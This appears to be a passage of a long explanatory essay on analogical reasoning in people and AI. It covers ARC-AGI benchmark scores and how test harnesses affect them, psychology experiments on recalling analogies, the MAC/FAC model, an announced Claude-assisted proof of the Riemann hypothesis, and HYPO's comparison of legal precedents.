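5 5 5 .   5 5 5 .       6 6 6 6   6 6 6 6       . 1 1 .
. . . .   . . . .       . . . .   . . . .       . . . .
. 3 3 .   . . . .       . . 8 .   . . . .       3 3 3 .
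```

At least two rules fit both demonstrations. Most people would say that the top and bottom objects disappear, which leaves only the two 1s in the test. The other rule, "keep the largest object", would leave the row of 7s. Two demonstrations can't rule out every alternative, so a solver also needs a sense of which rule the designer had in mind.

Some of Chollet's tasks are hard even for people, so Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell wrote easier ones for *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Their 480 tasks cover 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports the original scores as 91% for people, 52% for the program that had won an earlier ARC competition, and 25% for GPT-4.

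That lead soon disappeared. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks at low effort and 88% at high effort. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) returned to ConceptARC in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* to find out how reasoning models got their answers. They had three models state each rule as well as produce the grid, and compared them with the people in the 2023 study. Counting only people's first attempts lowered the human score to 73%.

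| | Grids as text | Grids as images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | 73.0% | – |

One of the tasks resembled the example above. A person wrote that the top and bottom objects should be removed. Claude gave much the same rule, but o3's rule, to remove the smallest objects, didn't fit all the demonstrations. Gemini sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the digit that stood for the colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test. The digits are arbitrary labels, and a person looking at coloured squares would have no reason to put green before grey.

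In the text version with Python, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The difference is smaller than it looks, because about 19% of people's correct grids came with no rule or one too unclear to classify. People gave both a correct grid and the intended rule on about 54% to 68% of all tasks, depending on how many of those unclassified cases are counted as the intended rule. For o3, the figure is at most about 55%.

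One objection is that people might use the same shortcuts if they saw digits instead of colours. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. Their main point is that a high score doesn't prove that a model has the ability the test was designed to measure. On images, the scores instead understated what o3 understood. With Python, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but drew the correct grid for only 29.2%.

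More test grids per task would catch more shortcuts. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) introduced 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each and tried them on models that anyone can download. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right but solved all ten on fewer than 24% of the tasks. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten on only about 1% of tasks, so it must have handled some rules reliably and others badly. It did worst on counting, telling same from different, and putting things in order. The study didn't test people or the leading commercial models.

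### ARC-AGI-2 and the 60% average

ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept the same format but made the rules harder. In May 2025, o3 scored only 3.0%. In July 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5%. In September, OpenAI reported 95.0% for its own GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

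Members of the public who took ARC-AGI-2 solved 60% of the tasks on average. ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts, so all the test-takers together would score 100%. The best models now clearly beat the average person, but that average doesn't show how well a practised puzzle-solver would do.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the demonstrations with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or how to finish a level, so the player has to find out by trying things. According to *Schema* (2026), anyone can play 25 of the 135 games, while ARC Prize keeps 55 for its own evaluations and 55 for a competition.

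Scores depend on how many actions the AI needs compared with a human baseline. For each level it finishes, its share of the credit is the baseline number of actions divided by its own number, squared. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of an AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10, which earns 1%. An AI that takes 20 would earn 25%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels earn nothing.

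A model could therefore finish every level and still score 62.7%, if it used about 26% more actions than the baseline on each one. At least some people solved every game, but OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The baseline seems to have changed. At launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it as the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize now describes it as the median among those who finished the level. The earlier baseline was more demanding, but the difference is much too small to explain the rise in scores since March.

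| | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% (revised from 0.25%) |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

### Why one model has two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It determines what input the model receives, how it acts and what information it can keep from one step to the next. In ARC-AGI-3, a harness might present the grid as an image, as digits or as a list of objects.

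Memory mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. Once the record of the game grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest moves. The model had to work out the game again before each action, using only a list of recent moves and some brief notes.

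OpenAI then let the model keep its reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with Astra. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep, while its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of results:

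| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

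Some harnesses supply much of the reasoning for the model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness people had built for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet objects to such harnesses, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he responded to OpenAI's results with GPT-5.6 Sol by saying that general settings open to all of a company's customers are fair. The Standard harness is still better for comparing models with each other, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players don't forget their plan after every move.

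Results since September have not changed the situation much. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% using the Strands harness, but this is a vendor's figure for its own product. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 on the hidden competition games in November. But competition entries must run without internet access, so they can't use models like Astra.

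### Has the human advantage closed or moved?

The best evidence that the gap has closed is how little experience Astra needed. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it could finish. But at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra learned these games faster than people did, whereas in the 2011 tests with irregular outlines, people learned the rules from far fewer examples than a standard learning program needed.

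Astra was much more expensive than the human testers, though. Its best run cost an average of about $342 per game over the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid the testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The older grid puzzles have become cheap by comparison. In the July newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto describes that model's cost per task on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as negligible.

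People have had an advantage over AI on each new ARC-AGI format, but it lasts for less time with each new test. People could pick up each format within minutes, while AI struggled at first. A preview of o3 scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI-1, but o3 scored only 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 a few months later. GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered both tests and still scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. AI took about five years to pass the average person on ARC-AGI-1, but only six months to go from almost nothing to near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. The low starting scores also exaggerated the gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games once it could retain its earlier reasoning.

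A more sceptical explanation is that companies trained their models for these formats. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, though ARC Prize attributed the model's jump to better reasoning. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. Beger and colleagues also report preliminary signs that models have adapted too closely to the usual digits in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

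Training of this kind probably explains part of the rise, but the results are still meaningful. Astra had to discover the rules of games that ARC Prize had withheld, and human testers also bring years of experience with games and puzzles. The more serious limit is that all these games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and a model can receive each grid as exact text. People no longer have an advantage on grids like these. ZendoWorld, where players have to interpret pictures and design their own examples, is the best evidence that people are still ahead elsewhere, but it came out before Astra and compared people directly only with GPT-5-mini.

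## Noticing a useful likeness that nobody pointed out

In nearly every test so far, the solver was given the things to compare. An analyst worried about two competing firms may know the proverb about the dogs, along with thousands of other stories, but nobody tells her that it bears on her problem. Psychologists use the term "analogical retrieval" for recalling such a case without a prompt.

Holyoak argues that AI has not yet advanced knowledge by noticing a useful likeness that nobody pointed out. His own experiments show that people often miss such likenesses too.

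### The general and the tumour

In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Karl Duncker introduced a problem in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. People usually get stuck on it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

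Mary Gick and Holyoak had students read a story about a general before they tried the problem. The general wants to attack a fortress, but a large army would set off the mines on the roads. He splits his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. Across their experiments, which they published in 1980 and 1983, the results were roughly as follows:

| What the students had | Share who found the solution |
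|---|---|
| No story | 10% |
| The general's story, without a hint | 30% |
| The general's story and a hint to use it | 75% |

The story raised the success rate by about 20 points without a hint and by about 65 points with one. So most of the students who could use the analogy didn't think of it on their own, even though they had read the story only minutes earlier. In one of the 1980 experiments, students memorized the general's story along with two unrelated ones. Only 20% then solved the problem without a hint, compared with 92% of those who got one.

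Gick and Holyoak looked for ways to make people think of the story. Adding a diagram or a statement of the general principle to a single story did little. Students did better when they read two stories with the same solution and described how the stories were alike. About 90% of the students who described the shared principle well then solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with about 30% of those who described it poorly. Some of that gap may reflect ability, since students who write good descriptions may also be good at solving problems.

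Children show a similar pattern. In The MIT Press Reader's *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, Holyoak describes an experiment in which children heard about a genie who rolls up his magic carpet and sends jewels through it to a distant bottle. The children then had to move some balls to a bowl they couldn't reach, using objects that included a large sheet of paper. One four-year-old rolled up the paper without a hint. Children aged 10 to 12 almost always found the solution, but some needed a hint.

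### Why the wrong memories come back

Dedre Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus studied which memories a new story brings back. For a 1993 paper, they gave people a set of stories to read. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk offers him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at her again.

About a week later, the same people read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. Some of the new stories were analogous to old ones. In one, a country's missiles miss their target, the country under attack offers to sell the attacker computers, and the attacker promises to leave it alone. Others were similar only on the surface, such as one in which an eagle gives a sportsman her feathers and he kills her with them.

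In one of the experiments, stories with only surface similarity reminded people of the original 53% of the time, while analogies did so only 12% of the time. Stories that were similar in both ways did hardly better than the surface matches, at 56%. Although people seldom recalled the original from an analogy, they rated the analogies as much sounder matches when they judged the pairs side by side.

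Experts may do better in their own field. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on molecular biology lab meetings in the 1990s and heard the scientists use analogies all the time. But almost all of these came from other work in biology, so the scientists did not have to connect things as different as a hawk and a missile.

### A cheap search, then a careful one

In 1995, Forbus, Gentner and Keith Law built a model of this pattern called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". MAC quickly searches everything in memory, and then FAC, which is the Structure-Mapping Engine, aligns the new case with the few memories that MAC selects.

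For the quick search, the model reduces each description to a list of how often each term occurs in it, ignoring how the terms are connected. It multiplies the new case's counts by those of each memory, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that long descriptions don't win just by being long. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Suppose the new case is the struggle between two firms in which a third gains, and memory holds three older cases:

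| Term | New case | Old price war | Merger | Dog fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRM | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| MARKET | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DOG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| BONE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CONTEST | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GAIN | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CAUSE | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BIGGER | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| MERGE | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | – | **0.92** | **0.84** | **0.15** |

The merger's products add up to 3×2 + 1×1 + 1×1 = 8. The two lists have lengths of √13 and √7, so the merger scores 8 / (√13 × √7) = 0.84. MAC sends FAC the best match and anything within 10% of its score, which here means a score of at least 0.83, so both the price war and the merger go through. FAC ranks the price war higher because its contest and gain correspond to those in the new case.

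The dog fight never reaches FAC. If the analyst had never heard of the old price war, the model would retrieve the merger, which is almost useless to her, even though FAC would have rated the dog fight a better match. Gick and Holyoak's students were in much the same position, since they could map the general's story onto the tumour problem once someone had done the first stage for them by pointing to the story.

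The quick search exists to save effort, and a computer may not need to save as much as a person does. Suppose that aligning two cases takes one second and that memory holds a million cases. One processor would need more than eleven days to align the new case with all of them, but a thousand processors would need about 17 minutes. A machine with descriptions to work from can therefore use more processors to overcome a bottleneck that people cannot.

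### How language models find a case

Many search systems now use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network produces from texts. The system looks for texts whose numbers are close to those of the query. The arithmetic is much the same as in MAC, but the network learns what the numbers stand for, so FIGHT and CONTEST can end up close together even though the words differ. With suitable training, even the texts about the dogs and the firms could end up close together. A single list of numbers for a whole story can still blur who did what to whom, so some systems add a second stage, similar in role to FAC, in which a model processes the query and each promising text together.

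A language model's training leaves traces of the proverb, the price war and the merger in the same set of connection strengths. When the model answers from memory, the words of the question affect which traces influence the answer. It has no separate library to search and no fixed cut-off like MAC's 10%. A reasoning model can also write down several possible analogies, test each against the problem, and discard most of them, much as FAC does.

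In a 2023 paper, Michihiro Yasunaga and colleagues found that language models gave better answers in mathematics and programming when told to recall related problems first. But telling a model to look for an analogy is already a hint in Gick and Holyoak's sense.

AnaloBench, which Xiao Ye and colleagues published in 2024, tested whether models could pick the most analogous stories from a pool of 200. Larger models did little better than smaller ones when the pool was large or the stories were long. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did well on the smaller pool that McGovern and colleagues used. In both tests, though, the models were told to find an analogous story, while Gick and Holyoak's unprompted students were not told that there was one to find.

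The radiation problem is a poor test for language models, because textbooks and web pages have explained its solution for decades. A fair test would need a new problem with a useful analogue that is in the model's training data but is never connected to the problem there. Open research problems are the closest available test.

### Holyoak's missing spark and Hinton's compost heap

In *Have humans lost their analogical edge?*, Holyoak (2025) accepts that ChatGPT solved analogies about as well as college students, but objects that a person had to pose them. He writes that the initial spark, when someone spontaneously notices that a known case might help explain a new one in a way that advances knowledge, "has yet to be struck by an AI". His example is the Roman engineer who noticed that sound rebounds off barriers much as water waves rebound off the shore, and proposed that sound is a wave.

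Holyoak also argues that AI doesn't choose its own problems, has no motivation to create, and generally can't tell which of its discoveries are interesting. These limits are separate from whether it can notice a useful likeness. If a person sets a problem and a model comes up with the case that solves it, the model has noticed the likeness, even though it would never have taken up the problem on its own.

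Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks that models routinely find remote likenesses. In a June 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he recalled asking GPT-4, before it had access to the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. GPT-4's answer was that their time and energy scales are very different, but both are chain reactions. A compost heap produces heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb produces neutrons faster as it gets more of them.

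Hinton believes that GPT-4 had found this likeness during training. It knows thousands of times more than any person but has far fewer connections than a brain, so it has to compress what it knows, and it can do that by storing once what many things have in common. Both of his examples begin, roughly, with growth in proportion to the amount already there:

dN/dt = kN, so N(t) = N(0)e^(kt)

N is heat in one case and the number of neutrons in the other, and k is vastly larger for the bomb. Suppose describing each process separately takes 100 units of storage, 80 of which describe this pattern of growth. Storing the pattern once reduces the total from 200 units to 80 + 20 + 20 = 120.

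If Hinton is right, a model might avoid the problem that MAC/FAC illustrates. A question about compost could activate the shared pattern, which could lead the model to the bomb even though descriptions of the two have hardly any words in common.

But the exchange with GPT-4 doesn't establish this. Hinton named both the heap and the bomb, so the analogy was posed, and GPT-4 may have worked out the likeness only when he asked. Storing two things in a common form also doesn't guarantee that thinking about one will bring the other to mind when it would help. Human brains presumably compress what they know too, and most of Gick and Holyoak's students still didn't think of the general.

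### Sparks in mathematics before November

Mathematics offers better evidence, because a person can pose an open problem without knowing what it resembles. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a possible example. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 solved an open problem on its own, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones. Peer review was still pending at the time, and the two areas are fairly close, but nobody seems to have pointed the model to those techniques.

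The second case concerns the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new related result while trying. Claude (2026), a paper on the result, credits the argument to the model and says Jarred Sumner, who posed the problem, guided the investigation. Scientific American, relying on Anthropic's account, describes the human role as little more than encouragement, such as telling Claude to keep going. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of itself vet them.

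The argument uses Sylvester's law of inertia, a result from linear algebra, to study a function from number theory. Anthropic says the work extends earlier mathematicians' ideas, so it is hard to say how much of that connection was new. The 650 failures suggest that a model may not need a flash of insight, because it can propose and check hundreds of connections, which few people have the patience to do.

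James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, told Scientific American that approaches of this kind offered no path to the hypothesis itself. The proof that came three months later used a different approach, which began with an analogy.

### The Riemann hypothesis and its simpler twin

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the error in a smooth estimate of how many primes there are below a number never grows much faster than that number's square root. For example, a standard estimate gives 78,628 primes below a million, whose square root is 1,000. The actual count is 78,498, so the estimate is 130 too high.

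Mathematicians have long known of a simpler setting that behaves in a similar way, that of polynomials such as x² + x + 1 with coefficients from a finite number system. In the smallest such system, the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Some polynomials are products of smaller ones, and the rest are the equivalent of primes. Of the 1,024 polynomials of degree 10 in this system, 99 are prime. The corresponding estimate is 1,024/10 = 102.4, so the error is 3.4, well below the square root of 1,024, which is 32.

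This example is easy, but the same setting has a much harder version of the hypothesis that concerns equations defining curves. André Weil proved it in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary method in 1969.

Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on how many solutions an equation can have. It works by building a helper polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. For instance, (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3, which mathematicians call a multiplicity of two. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if the helper polynomial has degree 100 and is zero five times at each solution, the equation has at most 20 solutions.

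Stepanov used derivatives to check for repeated zeros. The derivative of (x − 3)² is 2(x − 3), which is also zero at x = 3, so the zero there is repeated. Whole numbers have no such derivative, because a number like 17 contains no x to differentiate by. Anyone who wanted to apply Stepanov's method to the primes had to find a substitute for the derivative.

### What Alpöge suggested and what Claude supplied

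On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He also claimed a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends it to a family of related functions. He posted a four-page statement and the proof, written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

Alpöge says an analogy guided the work from early on. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge, who describes combining two quite different ideas from a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem. He then steered the work to "the right situation analogous to that toy setting", after which Claude began to outpace him. He calls the finished argument a descendant of Stepanov's.

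Alpöge had also noticed a likeness in OpenAI's work. OpenAI had released a large set of mathematical results in October, 706 by Understanding AI's count. Alpöge wrote that he recognized one of OpenAI's arguments at once as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. The timeline in his statement runs from that argument on 6 October to the proof on 16 November.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with finding a chain of mathematical transformations to replace the missing derivative, and Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge's own wording is less clear about who found the chain. He wrote that the ideas in the toy setting "led us" to it, which could mean either of them or both.

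The transformations are theta lifts. Each one turns a highly symmetric function into one with a different kind of symmetry, and each stands in for one more repeat of a zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, which is about 1,000 for primes up to a million.

Alpöge presents this as the line that would astonish other mathematicians, then adds, "what else could it be?" Stepanov's method also uses a multiplicity of about the square root of the size of the number system. Claude's suggestion therefore looks like what Gentner's theory calls a candidate inference, a piece of the familiar case carried over to fill a gap in the new one. Very roughly, the two arguments line up like this:

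| Stepanov's method for curves | The proof for whole numbers |
|---|---|
| A helper polynomial with many repeated zeros | Mathematical objects that are divisible many times over |
| Derivatives detect the repeats | Theta lifts stand in for the repeats |
| A polynomial's degree limits its zeros | An object's size limits how divisible it can be |
| The equation can't have too many solutions | A sum over the primes can't grow too large |

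The right-hand column draws partly on Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, which describes a tension between high divisibility and limited size as one of the proof's central ideas. The same tension exists in whole numbers, where a nonzero number divisible by 2 ten times over must be at least 1,024.

Carrying out this plan took far more than one analogy. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. The hard part uses theta lifts and several other tools from modern number theory to establish an upper bound for sums over the primes on long stretches of the number line. The rest shows that a zero in the wrong place would violate that bound. Alpöge says that Claude made tens of surprising contributions, and that he isn't yet an expert in the areas where Claude did most of the work.

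### Checked by machines and partly understood by people

The Lean code was about 17 million lines long. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks each step against basic logical rules. Independent versions of the kernel make it unlikely that a single bug could let a false proof through, but a valid proof is still of little use if it proves the wrong statement.

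*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, covers both points. Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted the result. The communities declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

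Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check that finished the same day. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of checks a day later.

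People's understanding has lagged behind. Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper, and the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge described a written version of more than 250,000 pages but later said he had been joking about its length.

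Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, none of which it proves outright. Others have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but Root.cz notes that AI did much of the writing and that no independent person had fully reviewed them. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it leaves out the central arithmetic bound. Mathematicians can therefore follow the outline and be confident of the conclusion, but the hardest part is not yet in a form they can readily study.

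### A rival proof without AI

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a draft by Alessandro Masullo, who was trying to prove an even broader version of the hypothesis. Vakil described it as "all human, with no AI". Masullo had worked on the problem for almost 12 years, and Conrad, his former adviser, had been reading the manuscript for months. Conrad said it took a completely different approach from Alpöge's and had no major gaps.

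Masullo himself said the draft wasn't ready for release. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that within about eight hours several people had pointed out problems they had found with the help of AI models. On page 522 of the 940-page manuscript, a note reminds the author to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. The draft may still lead to a proof, but for now it doesn't show that a person working alone found a connection that was enough to settle the question.

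### Who noticed the likeness?

Before any of this, in a March 2026 interview that Understanding AI quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao said he thought a proof might need either a new type of mathematics or "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas of mathematics". The second possibility is close to Holyoak's description of the analogical spark.

The proof connects distant areas of mathematics, but the broadest likeness behind it was old. Mathematicians had compared whole numbers with polynomials since the nineteenth century, and many had hoped to carry Weil's result across. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told Scientific American that a proof people understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that were only partly connected.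 Alpöge and Claude started from a known likeness and had to discover which parts corresponded where everyone else had got stuck.

Alpöge says he made the decisive early choice when he recognized Stepanov's method in OpenAI's argument and guided the work to the setting where the analogy held. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, read the announcement similarly and compared Alpöge and the AI to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. Both accounts fit Holyoak's view that people supply the initial insight.

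However, Claude did much more than solve an analogy that someone had laid out for it. Nobody told it how long the chain of lifts should be or gave it a list of theorems to choose from. It started from a person's analogy, but had to find the correspondences itself in areas that the person did not know well. In some of those steps, Claude may also have noticed remote likenesses that nobody had pointed out, though it is hard to tell which steps.

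The evidence on this point is also thin. It comes mainly from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude and wrote his account within days of finishing. He warned that his description of Claude's parts of the argument paraphrases a machine-written summary and might make no sense. The Lean code settles whether the argument is valid, but it does not record who thought of each step. The full conversations between Alpöge and Claude would be much better evidence.

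The August result is clearer evidence on this point, because Claude apparently received little mathematical direction, but it was a far smaller discovery. Together with Schmitt's report, it makes the strict form of Holyoak's claim, that AI has never found a useful likeness on its own, hard to defend. According to the best available account of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a person found the first useful likeness and the machine found many, possibly most, of the later ones.

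## Judging which similarities and differences matter: the case of legal precedent

Alpöge and Claude could test their analogy because a computer could check the proof that came from it. Most comparisons can't be checked this way. For example, a court may have to decide whether an old ruling about a stolen recipe governs a new dispute about stolen software. The judges have to decide which similarities and differences between the two cases matter.

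### Why similarity needs a purpose

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that similarity means little until we say what we are comparing things for.

Suppose we measure how similar two things are by counting the properties they share. Goodman treats a property as the class of things that have it, so every possible grouping counts as a property. A world that contains only two dogs and a bowl of soup has seven groupings: each thing alone, the three pairs, and all three together. The two dogs share two of these, their pair and the group of three. Each dog also shares two with the soup, so by this measure a dog is as similar to the soup as it is to the other dog. The same is true in larger worlds, because in a world of n things, any two share exactly 2^(n−2) of the 2^n − 1 properties.

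Counting only the important properties would exclude those nobody cares about, such as "being either the first dog or the soup", but Goodman argues that importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may sort suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the owners by destination.

Goodman accepts that similarity is clear enough once we have settled the purpose of the comparison, but he thinks the word "similar" then adds nothing. For example, saying that two suitcases are similar in weight only means that they weigh about the same.

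This doesn't make similarity useless, since people usually have a purpose when they compare things. Tversky's contrast model can also handle different purposes by giving features different weights, but it doesn't specify which weights to use. People rarely have to defend their choice in everyday life, but courts do. In common-law countries such as the United States, courts are supposed to follow earlier rulings, called precedents, in similar cases. A lawyer who wants a different result has to "distinguish" the precedent by pointing to a difference that justifies deciding the new case another way.

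### HYPO and the stolen recipe

Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built a program called HYPO that compares cases in US trade secret law. It describes each case by facts that strengthen or weaken one side's position (Ashley and Rissland 1987, *Compare and Contrast*). Ashley and Rissland called these facts dimensions, but later researchers often use a simpler yes-or-no version called factors.

In a made-up example with factors, a bakery claims that a rival stole its secret process for frozen dough. There are two precedents. The owner of the secret won the Miller case, and the rival won the Hobbs case.

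| Factor | Favours | Dough case | Miller (owner won) | Hobbs (rival won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner kept the recipe locked up | Owner | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rival's product is identical | Owner | Yes | No | No |
| The rival signed a secrecy agreement | Owner | No | Yes | No |
| The owner told outsiders | Rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone could work out the recipe from the product | Rival | No | No | Yes |

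The dough case shares two factors with Miller (the locked recipe and the outsiders) but only the outsiders with Hobbs. Miller is the closer precedent because it shares everything that Hobbs does and more. If each precedent had shared a factor that the other did not, HYPO would have kept both as alternative ways to argue the case.

The rival's lawyer will then look for differences. The owner in Miller had a secrecy agreement and the bakery has none, which is a good reason to treat the cases differently. The bakery can also point to an identical product, which the owner in Miller couldn't, but this difference doesn't help the rival. If the owner in Miller won without that evidence, the bakery has an even better claim with it. The contrast model would treat the identical product as making the cases less similar, because only one of them has it, but in legal argument an unshared factor counts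 against a precedent only if it makes the new case weaker for the side that won the earlier one.

By this rule, there are three distinctions between Hobbs and the bakery's case. The rival in Hobbs could show that anyone could work out the recipe, which the bakery's rival can't do. The bakery also has two strengths that the owner in Hobbs lacked, the locked recipe and the identical product.

HYPO could also take account of differences in degree. Ashley and Rissland based one example on a real dispute over power packs for automatic doors, in which a company called Crown had revealed its design to a handful of outsiders. HYPO first produced an argument for the defendant, citing Midland-Ross, a case in which the owner lost after revealing its secrets. Its argument for Crown was that Midland-Ross had told 100 outsiders, far more than Crown, and that Data General had won another case despite telling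 6,000. Its reply for the defendant was that Data General's outsiders had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's had not.

The program also looked for facts that would have changed the argument. If Crown's outsiders had agreed to secrecy, Data General would have become the closest precedent and Crown would have had a strong case.

The court in the real dispute also relied on Midland-Ross, but this is only one case. Ashley and Rissland had already chosen which facts matter in trade secret law and decided which side each one favoured, so HYPO avoided Goodman's problem by using a human standard of relevance.

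### Sunstein's copilot

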